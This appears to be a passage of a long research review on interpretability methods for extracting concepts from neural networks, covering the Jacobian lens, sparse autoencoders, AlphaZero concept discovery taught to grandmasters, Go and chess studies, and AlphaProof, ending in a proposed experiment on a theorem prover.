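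When the prompt said that the problem was very likely unsolvable, only the verbalization probe's prediction changed in 27 to 55 per cent of cases, depending on the model. Only the knowledge probe's prediction changed in 8 to 13 per cent, and both changed in 7 to 20 per cent. The team infers that the hint mainly affects what the models say. But the knowledge probe's prediction changed in 15 to 30 per cent of cases altogether, even though the problems were the same, so calling what it detects "knowledge" may overstate it. The probe could be partly detecting awkward wording left behind when the dataset's creators altered the problems, which would be another failure of specificity.

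### Reading a model through words it could say

Probes need labelled examples of the concept. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a method called the Jacobian lens that starts from the model's vocabulary instead. For each token, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, immediately or later in the text.

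The method has three steps.

1. At a chosen layer, the researchers compute how a small change in the activations at one position would change the model's final-layer state at that position and every later one.
2. They average this effect over many positions in 1,000 passages of text, which gives one matrix for the layer.
3. They multiply the activations they want to read by this matrix and pass the result through the model's output layer, which gives every token a score.

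As a formula,

scores = W · norm(Jh), where J = average of ∂h(final)/∂h

Here h is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, W is the output layer, and norm is a rescaling step. A final function turns the scores into probabilities. Averaging matters because the effect within a single passage would mix the model's general tendency to name a concept with what that passage required. An older method, which Baeumel and colleagues used to study addition, applies the output layer directly to intermediate states. It works less well in earlier layers, where the model encodes information differently.

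Typically, only about 25 of these token directions are meaningfully active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of states that such small combinations can describe. The J-space accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's activations.

The clearest mathematical example is the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered with 49 without writing down any working. In the lens's ranking, 21 reached the top roughly 70 per cent of the way through the model, 42 about 8 percentage points later, and 49 in a still later layer. Activation patching confirmed that the model used the intermediate results at those depths. In another experiment, the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to evaluate 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence, and the lens showed "nine" followed by "seven".

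The best evidence of a causal effect comes from outside mathematics. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answered 8, and the lens showed "spider". When the researchers replaced the spider direction with the ant direction, the answer changed to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer in 70 per cent of 50 test questions for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5.

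Another experiment resembles the swap test that a compactness feature would have to pass. The researchers made the same swap of France for China in prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and all three answers changed to match. Across 16 question types about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swaps.

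These swaps worked poorly for number words, which is a reason for caution about locating mathematical concepts this way. Either the model computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or it represents them in a form that does not align with the directions for number words. The second explanation would fit the circular number codes found in other models, but the experiment does not show which is correct.

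A model can also use information without involving the J-space. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and exchanged Spanish for French only at the tokens of the accompanying question. The model named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning more than routine processing. If a model's use of compactness had become routine, the lens might show little of it, or show a word that had no influence on the proof.

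### Concepts that have no word

The lens gives one direction per token, so it can label only concepts that have a single-token name. "Prompt injection" appears as two separate words, which the reader has to connect. "Class field tower" would presumably appear as three words, all with everyday meanings. The paper describes extensions for longer phrases, but the analyst still has to supply the phrase. A concept that originated in a model might have no phrase at all, or it might appear only faintly, as several loosely related words.

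The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to one another. A readout of "compact", "closed" and "bounded" would not show whether the model was inferring compactness from the other two properties or had detected that this inference fails in the space being considered. That difference could determine whether the proof is correct.

None of the studies of approach clusters, provers, solvability and the J-space directly tests a graduate- or research-level concept. The problems in PutnamBench come closest to that level, but the direction that Kirtania and Iyer steered on them encoded informal reasoning. The J-space experiments are the most similar in design to a direct test, although their mathematics is arithmetic.

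### What sparse autoencoders could add

A sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations and does not depend on the model's vocabulary, so in principle it could pick out a concept that has no name. It approximates an activation vector h as

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where each d is a fixed direction and each f is a strength, which is never negative and is usually zero. This suits a property that is simply present or absent, as compactness might be, but it is awkward for a concept with many values arranged in a curve or a higher-dimensional shape. Kirtania and Iyer, whose steering relies on straight directions, acknowledge that not every feature fits that assumption.

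GPT-J encodes the last digit of a number on a circle. An autoencoder could represent the circle's ten points exactly with ten features, one for each digit. Each feature would look like a rule such as "ends in 7", so an analyst who saw only the list of features could mistake the circle for ten separate heuristics.

A quantity that varies continuously around the circle needs more features. If only one can be active at a time, n evenly spaced directions leave an error of up to sin²(π/n) of the vector's squared length, so keeping the error below 1 per cent takes 32 features. If two can be active together, three evenly spaced directions can rebuild every point exactly, but none of them has to correspond to anything a person would recognise. The number of features therefore depends partly on the autoencoder's settings and is weak evidence of how many concepts the model has.

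Analysts can partly correct for this by looking for groups of features whose directions lie in the same plane and plotting the activations in that plane. This would probably matter for many mathematical concepts. The dimension of a space and the size of a class group, for example, both take many values, and a model might arrange those values in a shape no single feature reveals.

When researchers already know which concept they are looking for, an autoencoder may not be worthwhile. They can label examples of compact and non-compact spaces and train a probe directly, which avoids the risk that an autoencoder splits the concept across several features or misses it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* notes that autoencoders also take substantial resources to train, and that somebody must still interpret each feature they produce.

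The case for using autoencoders is much stronger when nobody knows what to look for, because they can propose candidate features without labels. Most of these candidates, even those with no obvious name, will not be new mathematical ideas. The Anthropic researchers found that only a small fraction of autoencoder features line up with the J-space, and that most of the rest track low-level syntax and bookkeeping.

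Researchers could narrow the list by keeping features that are active in successful proofs and inactive in failed attempts at the same theorems. If a feature represents an unfamiliar idea, the texts that activate it most strongly might look like unrelated proofs from different fields. But researchers can test for a causal effect before naming the feature. They can switch it off, see which proofs the model can no longer complete, and ask mathematicians what those proofs share.

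## Concepts extracted from superhuman game players

Researchers extracted unnamed concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays chess better than any person, and used them to teach four of the world's best players. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game, so it can't have picked up its concepts by imitating people.

The program combines a neural network with a search procedure. The network takes a position, assigns a probability to each possible move, and predicts the game's result. The search uses the network to explore how the game might continue, then picks a move. During training, the network learns to predict the move the search will pick and the result of the game.

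### Looking for concepts that people already have

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's network, excluding its search. They chose concepts that a short program can calculate, such as whether a player still has both bishops or can capture the opponent's queen. Some came from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and they wrote 116 others. For each concept, they trained linear probes at every layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games.

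Probes for many concepts did badly until about 32,000 training steps and then improved quickly. Accuracy typically rose over the first ten of the network's 20 blocks, then levelled off or fell. The team suggests that the later blocks choose a move or compute features that were not among the probed concepts.

One probe of AlphaZero's network predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. Its largest errors included 12 positions that it rated better for White than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen during an exchange of pieces. The network apparently looks a little way ahead, while Stockfish handles exchanges in its search, not in its scoring rules.

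McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these probes, like others, show correlation but not causation. The probes can also detect only concepts that researchers listed in advance.

### Comparing the lines AlphaZero chose and rejected

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used AlphaZero's search instead of human labels to find concepts that no one had already listed. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge that helps with some task and contains nothing irrelevant. They assume that the network represents each concept as a direction in its activations.

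The researchers began with positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, chose different moves. With that gap, the stronger version would score about 60 per cent against the other. The right move in these positions probably depends on something AlphaZero learned late in training. They then ran the search from each position and compared the line of play it rated highest with lines it rated clearly lower.

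For each concept, they looked for a vector v that solves this problem:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every move t up to T

Here z⁺(t) is the network's activations t moves into the preferred line, z⁻(t) is the same for a rejected line, and T is the length of the line. The product v · z measures how strongly the activations point along v, so the inequality requires the preferred line to contain at least as much of the concept as the rejected line at every move. ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and keeping it small pushes most of them to zero. The inequality needs a positive margin, because otherwise a vector of zeros would satisfy it.

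As a made-up example, suppose the activations are only three numbers long. Subtracting the rejected line's activations from the preferred line's gives (1, 0, 0) after one move and (2, −1, 0) after two. With a margin of 1, the smallest vector that works is (1, 0, 0), whose dot products with these differences are 1 and 2. The concept would be whatever the first number represents. The problem is convex, so a standard solver can find the best vector without getting stuck on a worse one.

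When a plan is good because it avoids something, such as losing a piece, the team reverses the inequality. They also add rejected lines that branch off later in the plan, which makes it harder for a vector to fit by accident. But the two layers they searched each have 16,384 dimensions, so many vectors could still separate a few lines of play from a single position.

### Two filters

Schut and colleagues discarded most of the vectors they found. They first checked whether a weaker network could learn from each one.

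1. They found other positions where the same vector separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They call these positions prototypes.
2. As a student, they took the latest earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version's choice of move on fewer than 20 per cent of the prototypes.
3. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes.
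4. They tested the student on the rest.

This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. For the rest, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes brought the student to a level that would have taken AlphaZero 10,000 to 250,000 training steps to reach by self-play. Students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved much less.

However, the students trained on prototypes also did better on random positions. The prototypes seem to have been good training material in general, so the concept may not account for all the improvement on its own test positions.

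The other filter tested for novelty. The team recorded the network's activations on AlphaZero's games and on grandmasters' games, found the main directions in each set, and measured how accurately they could rebuild a concept vector from each set of directions. A concept passed only if the error was smaller with the directions from AlphaZero's games, however many directions they used. This removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts, so out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would survive the teaching test and 17 or 18 would survive both.

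The novelty filter measures what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might understand an idea but rarely get to use it against a strong opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that judgements of novelty are partly subjective, since almost any new chess concept will resemble some broad known one, such as sacrificing material for a long-term advantage.

### Teaching the grandmasters

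Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in a three-phase study using puzzles based on the surviving concepts. Each puzzle was a prototype position, and its solution was AlphaZero's preferred move.

1. Each player tried four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. The player studied the same puzzles together with AlphaZero's preferred lines.
3. The player tried new puzzles for the same concepts.

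The team randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. They never told the players which concept a puzzle belonged to and gave each player different concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying AlphaZero's lines and 24 of 51 afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

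On one concept, a grandmaster went from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to solving 2 of 4. In one of these puzzles, the player initially wanted to move a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, provokes Black into pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreats the bishop to e3. The pawn move weakens the position of Black's king, which makes a later queen sacrifice work. White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop worth six together, and ends up with the better position, whereas White would be losing without the pawn on h6.

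In another puzzle for the same concept, White prepares to sacrifice the pawn in front of its king to open the board. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic and preventive purposes, but they admit it isn't clear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. They also built a graph of links between concept vectors, in which this concept connects to the familiar ideas of gaining space and recapturing pieces.

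### What the study can't show

The improvement from 0 to 2 could easily be luck. A player with the same one-in-four chance of solving every puzzle in both phases would score 0 of 4 in the first and at least 2 of 4 in the second about 8 per cent of the time. With 13 independent concepts, this would happen for at least one of them in about two studies out of three.

The combined result is harder to attribute to chance, but it is less certain than the published figures suggest. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If the gains add up to 11 puzzles over 13 concepts, with eight rises and two falls, the standard error must be at least 0.32. The gain would probably still be statistically significant, but only if we treat the 13 concepts as independent, and they come from just four people.

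A more serious problem is that the team reports no control group. Between the two tests, the players saw 12 or 16 examples of AlphaZero's play, and they may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and reply that players at this level already look for surprising moves routinely. That seems reasonable, but the players also had to match AlphaZero's choice to get a puzzle right. Learning what kinds of moves AlphaZero tends to choose would raise their scores even if they had learned none of the 13 concepts.

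The study had no second group of players who studied AlphaZero's solutions to random positions from its games, although the team made this comparison for the student networks. World champions are hard to recruit, and the researchers present the study only as a proof of concept.

### A concept without a circuit

Even if the gains came entirely from the concepts, the researchers would not have recovered a circuit. A concept vector doesn't show which components compute the concept, which features of the board they respond to, or how the result affects the choice of move. Stander and colleagues could describe what the neurons in their permutation networks test for, and could break the circuit by reversing one sign. No comparable account exists for any of AlphaZero's concepts.

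The vectors appear to have some causal effect. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that amplifying a concept vector changes how AlphaZero plays. This goes further than the probes for human concepts did, but it does not explain how AlphaZero gets from the board to a move.

The grandmasters didn't need those steps. They learned from examples, as chess players usually do, so nobody had to put the vector into words, and it only determined which examples belonged together. The result is encouraging for anyone who doubts that large networks have readable circuits, but whether it helps with mathematics depends on finding a substitute for AlphaZero's search.

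The method also has limits within chess. It can find only concepts that the network represents as sparse directions, and it looks for one concept per plan, although a good plan may combine several. Another network trained the same way might not have the same concepts. McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero four times and compared the four networks' replies at one point in a common opening. Two gave about 90 per cent of the probability to one move, and the other two gave nearly as much to a different move. Many experts today consider the two moves equally good.

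### Familiar concepts in unfamiliar positions

A network that has a concept should be able to apply it in positions unlike those it has seen. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* using Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings are useless. The transformer they studied, which has 270 million parameters, plays ordinary chess at grandmaster level without search, but its Chess960 play is closer to an amateur's.

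The team trained probes for six human concepts, such as control of the centre, on standard positions, then tested them on 240 Chess960 positions that strong players had labelled. With the most accurate kind of probe, accuracy fell from 83.6 to 72.4 per cent for knight outposts (secure advanced squares for a knight) and from 77.2 to 72.9 per cent for control of the centre. The abstract reports a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, but the drops in the detailed results for all three kinds of probe are roughly 1.5 to 12 percentage points.

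Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model relies on memorised patterns and doesn't understand the concepts abstractly. The drop in accuracy on Chess960 seems too small to support that conclusion. The most accurate kind of probe still got more than 70 per cent right on every concept. Some of the drop may also come from the probes, which could have learned to use features that usually accompany a concept in standard chess. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did no better, but they had just 40 labelled positions per concept to learn from.

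Accuracy also fell with depth, from 70 to 85 per cent in the early layers to between 50 and 65 per cent by layer 15 of 18. The researchers describe the later layers as increasingly alien. McGrath and colleagues offered a less dramatic explanation for AlphaZero that fits just as well. Once a network has assessed the centre, it may no longer need to keep that assessment in a readable form while it chooses a move. Late layers could also contain concepts that people lack, which is why Schut and colleagues searched there.

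### Motifs written as code

Another approach describes good play without looking at activations. In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) had language models propose motifs, which are properties that a position either has or lacks, and write each one as a Python function. A programmer can read such a function and run it on any new position, which isn't possible with a vector.

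The BinProp method checks each proposed motif against 100,000 winning positions and 100,000 losing ones. A material advantage, for example, appeared in 61.5 per cent of the winning positions and 5.5 per cent of the losing ones. BinProp keeps a motif if the difference between the two percentages is more than one point and the motif doesn't largely duplicate a better one. After 100 proposals, it explains a move by picking motifs that are useful in general and that separate the positions after that move from those after a weaker one.

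Press and Golubev tested the motifs in each explanation on 24 unseen positions:

- eight in which the player made the better move and kept its advantage
- eight in which the player made the weaker move
- eight in which the player made the better move but later lost the advantage through a mistake

Testing motifs on positions with a later mistake helps identify those that describe only incidental details. For example, "Black has a pawn on d6" might be true after the better move and false after the weaker one, but it will often stay true after the later mistake too. A motif's score is its lowest accuracy across the groups. The table covers four of the eight models and compares explanations that models gave when asked directly with those from BinProp.

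| Model | Asked directly | With BinProp |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3.1% | 29.6% |
| Opus 5 | 4.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.2% | 20.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 17.3% | 21.4% |

When asked directly about one position, Fable 5 answered that White had a queen on d1 and Black had one on a5. This fitted the examples it had seen, but it was also true of every position with a later mistake, so the answer scored zero. Of the eight models, Fable 5 did worst when asked directly and best with BinProp. It could evidently write useful motifs, but it needed a large set of positions to check them against. This is a good reason not to trust a language model's unaided explanation of why a move is strong, even when it fits the case at hand.

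The scores are low even with BinProp. A function that answered at random for each position would average about 35 per cent, and real motifs can score lower because similar boards tend to share properties, so a motif that is true of one is often true of all of them. The scores are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for judging how much chess a motif captures.

Fifteen titled players compared the two kinds of explanation and chose BinProp's in 59.9 per cent of 232 comparisons. The 95 per cent interval, 48.5 to 70.9 per cent, includes 50 per cent, so there may be no real preference.

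BinProp also found useful motifs in Go, draughts and shogi without further tuning. But many of its chess motifs are ideas any club player knows, such as having extra material or a pair of bishops. Press and Golubev say they don't measure whether a motif matches the engine's internal reasoning, so an explanation could do well on their test using a concept the engine doesn't represent.

### What Go players learned from engines

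People can also learn from a superhuman player just by studying its games. Press and Golubev give the example of chess masters who noticed that AlphaZero tended to advance its rook's pawn against a castled king. The record is longer in Go, because professionals began training with neural engines after AlphaGo beat the top player Lee Sedol in 2016.

In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They measured what they call strategic tension, which is high when one move could affect the fate of many parts of the board. To calculate it, they used the engine KataGo to predict who would end up controlling each point. They then added a stone at random, recorded how the predictions changed, and repeated this many times.

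The team gave two groups of stones a strong link if they were close together and the predictions for them tended to change together. It also linked groups to disputed areas of the board. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting matrix of links, which grows as more parts of the board depend on one another. For example, two groups joined by a link of strength 1 have a tension of 1, while three groups with links of strength 1 between every pair have a tension of 2.

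Professionals sustained more tension after 2016 than between 2000 and 2015, and their level of tension came close to that of Leela Zero, a neural engine. The rise started around 2008, well before AlphaGo. Cerioli and colleagues point out that Go programs based on tree search had begun to improve by then. Tension then rose sharply between 2016 and 2019 and settled at a higher level. The timing fits the idea that players learned from engines, but the data are observational, so other changes in professional Go could also explain the rise.

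Higher tension doesn't in itself mean better play, since beginners create more of it than masters, and random moves create more than professionals do. The team found that amateurs' tension comes from close fighting, while modern professionals' tension involves coordination across the whole board. Modern professionals also place stones slightly closer to the previous move than earlier professionals did, and more often next to enemy stones. Neither habit makes their placement more like the engines', so they don't seem to have copied where engines tend to put their stones.

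This does not show whether the players learned general concepts or particular sequences. Earlier studies that Cerioli and colleagues cite link exposure to AI with better and more original moves, but also with play that converges on fewer patterns, as we would expect if players were memorising. Researchers could test professionals on positions that rarely occur in engine games, as the Chess960 study did with a network. They could also compare players who study engine games freely with players who study only puzzles selected using a concept vector, to see whether extracting the concept adds anything to ordinary study.

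## Whether the game method fits mathematics

The researchers who used AlphaZero to teach grandmasters needed its search but not a circuit. The nearest counterpart in mathematics is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that looks for proofs in Lean. As Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025) explain in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, its design follows AlphaZero's, with a neural network guiding a tree search. AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, after two to three days of computation on each.

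### States, moves and values in a prover

A state in AlphaProof consists of the available facts and remaining goals that Lean displays partway through a proof. A move is a tactic, a short command that changes the state. Suppose the theorem is that some prime is larger than n. One possible tactic is "let p := minFac (n! + 1)", which defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. For n = 4, p is the smallest prime factor of 25, which is 5. The prover then has to show that p is always larger than n.

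The value estimate predicts how many tactics remain. Each tactic costs one point, so a state five tactics from the end has a value of −5. If a tactic splits the goal into separate parts, the prover must prove all of them, and the value is that of the longest. Parts needing three and seven tactics give −7, not −10, which encourages AlphaProof to split goals into parts of similar difficulty. The search converts the value V of trying a tactic into a score:

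Q = γ^(−V−1)

Here γ is a number below 1. If γ were 0.9, a line with two tactics left would score 0.9 and one with eleven left would score 0.35. The search favours high scores but also explores some tactics it has rarely tried.

The network has 3 billion parameters and reads each state as text. Hubert and colleagues report no analysis of its activations. Nobody else appears to have published one, so we don't know whether the network represents mathematical concepts as directions, which the chess method assumes. Kirtania and Iyer's steering of other provers is only indirect evidence.

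### The ingredients compared

| Ingredient | AlphaZero | AlphaProof |
|---|---|---|
| Search tree | Lines rated better or worse | Finished proofs, dead ends and unfinished lines |
| Value estimate | Expected result of the game | Number of tactics left |
| Human record | Grandmasters' games, not used in training | Human proofs, used in training |
| Weaker student | Earlier versions | Earlier versions |
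| Test for experts | Find AlphaZero's move | Find a step that leads to a proof |

An unfinished line in the search tree may be a good one that the search had no time to complete, so researchers can't assume it is worse than a finished one. However, AlphaProof can also try to disprove goals, and if it disproves one on a rejected line, that line is certainly a dead end. Researchers would have to save these lines themselves, because AlphaProof's training discards failed attempts. They would also have to follow one branch at a time when a proof splits.

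The value estimate measures the length of a proof, which is a poor guide to its depth. Some tactics carry out long calculations automatically, so a value near zero may mean only that one of them can finish the proof. The same concern applies to *LeanProgress* (George, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which guides a search by predicting how far a proof has progressed.

The comparison with a human record is the part of the game method that fits mathematics worst. AlphaProof's network, unlike AlphaZero's, learned from human work. It trained first on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 steps from human proofs in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Those steps still made up a tenth of its examples in the main phase of training. If AlphaProof used a concept missing from Mathlib, the concept could easily have come from a textbook. Comparing AlphaProof's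 proofs with Mathlib's would also pick up differences between competition problems and library theorems.

A prover trained without human proofs would avoid the contamination. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that learns from its own successful searches and uses human-written problems only for evaluation. It has discovered tens of thousands of theorems, though someone would still have to decide which matter.

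Finding a student is much easier. The final AlphaProof solves about 30 per cent of past Olympiad problems with only 300 search steps, a rate that earlier versions could not match even with far more search, so there should be many states where two versions differ.

Mathematics also allows a better test for experts. Mathematicians could propose any step, and researchers could accept it if it leads to a proof that Lean verifies. They wouldn't have to match the prover's choice, as the grandmasters had to match the chess engine's.

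Mathematicians may have little to learn from AlphaProof. Its Olympiad solutions, combined with another system's solution to a geometry problem, earned a silver-medal score, but it failed on both combinatorics problems. Stronger systems now exist, so AlphaProof resembles AlphaZero more in design than in strength.

### The analogy as an argument

The case for trying the chess method on a prover has three premises.

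1. Researchers extracted teachable concepts from AlphaZero by comparing lines that its search preferred with lines that it rejected.
2. A prover has a counterpart to everything the method used.
3. The method did not depend on anything else about chess.

The premise about counterparts is mostly true, apart from the human record. The premise that nothing else about chess mattered is harder to defend.

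Every chess position has the same 64 squares, so researchers can compare the activations from any two positions number by number. Proof states have no common layout. One may concern a prime and another a map of the plane, and their texts differ in length. Hubert and colleagues faced a version of this problem in training. All chess games start from one position, but no single mathematical statement leads to all the others, so they needed about 80 million formal problems, which a language model translated from roughly 1 million in ordinary language.

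This makes comparison harder but not impossible. Todd and colleagues' small transformer had the same internal state for identity questions regardless of the symbols and group used, so a network can represent a property across very different inputs. Researchers could also start with variants of one problem, which share most of their objects. AlphaProof already trains on hundreds of thousands of such variants when it works on a hard problem.

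Another difficulty is that a proof can succeed without containing an insight worth teaching. *AlphaProof Paper (discussion)*, a thread started by Wieser (2025), includes AlphaProof's proof of a problem from the 2018 Putnam competition for undergraduates. The problem gives a smooth map f from the plane to itself, with conditions on its derivatives, and asks for a proof that f never sends two points to the same place. AlphaProof supposes that f(a) = f(b) for two different points and considers

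g(t) = f(b + t(a − b)) · (a − b)

as t goes from 0 to 1. The conditions force g to increase throughout, but g(0) = g(1), which is a contradiction.

That is a good idea to teach, but it is standard and takes up only a few lines of the proof. Much of the rest deals with notation. Near the end, AlphaProof supplies some facts about squares that an automatic tactic for inequalities needs to complete the calculation. An earlier version of AlphaProof might prove many more theorems if it learned which squares to supply. The skill would then pass the teaching filter, although a mathematician would gain almost nothing from it. Researchers could remove some such concepts by checking whether the student still improves without the automatic tactics.

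Some of the insight may also come from outside the prover. For Olympiad problems that asked for an answer as well as a proof, a separate language model generated 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof disproved 99 per cent of the wrong candidates for one problem, 98 per cent for another and 7 per cent for a third. Its proofs therefore started from a given answer, and its activations may contain little about how to find one.

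The objection about new definitions is the hardest to answer. *On the Mechanical Creation of Mathematical Concepts* (Asvin G., 2025) distinguishes implicit concepts, which change the moves a solver tries first, from explicit concepts, which make new moves available. In the paper's example, two diagonally opposite corners are removed from a chessboard, and the solver must determine whether dominoes can cover the other 62 squares. Trying one arrangement after another reveals almost nothing. But each domino covers one light and one dark square, and the missing corners have the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and 30 of the other, and no arrangement can work. Colouring is not a domino placement, so a better ranking of placements would never have produced it.

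The concepts in a game-playing network are all implicit in this sense, because the legal moves never change. Asvin G. considers AlphaProof limited in the same way because it works within a fixed framework. Hubert and colleagues acknowledge that competition problems use a fixed library of concepts, and they describe extending that library as a future challenge.

AlphaProof is a little more flexible than this suggests. The tactic about n! + 1 introduces an object that does not appear in the theorem. On hard problems, the network can also train on variants of the problem while trying to solve it. With the largest compute budgets, this raised its success rate on past Olympiad problems to 58.3 per cent, compared with 43.7 per cent for a long search alone. But a name introduced in one proof does not become a definition that later proofs can use.

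A different reply is that explicit concepts become implicit with use. Students of topology learn the definition of compactness once, then spend years learning to notice when an argument needs it. The chess method could be used to look for this ability to notice in a prover. For new definitions, a system that writes them down may be better, because nobody would need to extract them from activations. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) proposes such a system, in which new concepts emerge from the interaction between posing questions, forming definitions and attempting proofs. The chess method therefore seems better suited to finding out when a prover uses known concepts than to finding new definitions.

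### Knots and an unexpected inequality

Mathematicians have already taken ideas from narrow models without using a search tree. The best-known case, published by Davies and colleagues in 2021, concerns knots. A knot is a closed loop in space, and a knot invariant is a quantity that stays the same when we deform the loop without cutting it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) compares invariants to fingerprints.

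Davies and colleagues suspected a connection between geometric invariants, which describe the space around a knot, and the signature, a whole number from algebra. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometric invariants, and its accuracy suggested that the connection was real. They then used attribution, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction. Three inputs stood out, all describing the surface of a thin tube around the knot.

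The mathematicians combined these three into a new quantity, the slope, and conjectured that it is close to twice the signature. *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) recounts what happened next. The team constructed knots that violated the first version of the conjecture, then refined it into a theorem that they could prove:

|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here c is a constant, "volume" refers to the volume of the space around the knot, and r is the injectivity radius, which is small when that space contains very short loops.

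The network provided evidence that a relationship existed, and attribution showed which inputs mattered. People chose the invariants, defined the slope, found the counterexamples and proved the theorem. They did not need to find a circuit in the network, because attribution relates inputs to outputs and the proof doesn't depend on how the network works.

They may not have needed the network either. *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a review of the work, argues that more traditional statistics could have provided the same insight about knots. It also objects to the claim that AI guided human intuition, saying instead that the experiments indicated which conjectures deserved study. The review makes an exception for the team's other result, in representation theory. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that attribution helped there with a conjecture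 about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials. If the review is right about knots, the knot result is weak evidence that a network's internal representations contain ideas people would otherwise miss.

### Quivers and unlabelled clusters

The second case did use internal representations. A quiver is a set of points joined by arrows, with no arrow from a point to itself and no pair of opposite arrows between two points. Mutation at a point j changes a quiver in three steps.

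1. For every path i → j → k, add an arrow i → k.
2. Reverse every arrow that touches j.
3. Delete any pairs of opposite arrows.

For example, mutating i → j → k at j gives the triangle i → k → j → i, and mutating again at j restores the original quiver. Mathematicians want to know when some sequence of mutations turns one quiver into another. This is hard in general, but for some families of quivers a short list of patterns is enough to decide.

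He, Jenne and colleagues (2024), in *Machines and Mathematical Mutations*, trained a graph neural network to sort quivers into six families. The network passes information along each quiver's arrows. It trained on quivers with up to 10 points and reached 99.2 per cent accuracy on quivers with 11. Accuracy fell to 89.1 per cent at 20 points, perhaps because a network with four layers can't recognise large patterns.

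The team first looked at type D, a family that mathematicians had already divided into four subtypes. The training labels did not include the subtypes, but a linear classifier could separate them with 99.7 per cent accuracy using the 32 numbers in the network's third layer. A second network, trained to highlight the arrows that mattered most, tended to pick out the patterns that define each subtype.

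The causal test gave a less clear result. When the team deleted the highlighted arrows from 32,066 type D quivers, the network should have reclassified them as type A. It did so for 46.5 per cent but classified 44.4 per cent as type E. The researchers suggest that the highlighting was inexact and that the deletions produced quivers unlike any in the training data. We can't conclude from this test that the network relies only on the patterns mathematicians use.

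The team then turned to a related family, type D̃, for which they knew of no such full description. They worked out by hand that many quivers in this family consist of two type D patterns joined together. The network's third layer separated the remaining quivers into two clusters. The researchers examined examples from each and saw that quivers in one cluster had a single central cycle, while those in the other had two. They used this to write a complete list of patterns and proved it correct. After circulating the paper, they learned that their theorem follows from work Henrich published in 2011.

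The network grouped the examples, and people interpreted the groups and supplied the proof. The researchers accept that a mathematician could have reached the same list by performing mutations exhaustively, so the network mainly saved tedious work. Again, nobody recovered a circuit. But the case is a useful test because the researchers found Henrich's theorem late, which shows that clusters in a network can lead people to a correct research result they did not already know.

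### A proposed experiment

No one appears to have applied the chess method to a prover. The proposal below would apply it to one with a saved search tree and accessible activations.

1. Choose about 2,000 Lean theorems in topology and analysis, including many that never mention compactness but have proofs that use it. They should be at the limit of the prover's ability. *Artificial Intelligence and the Structure of Mathematics* (2026) describes a system, Minimo, that uses this threshold to identify interesting problems.
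2. Find states from which the latest version completes a proof and an earlier version, with the same search budget, does not.
3. Pair each successful line with a rejected line that contains a disproved goal.
4. Average the activations over the text of each state, and look for a sparse direction that separates the pairs in at least 20 theorems about different objects.
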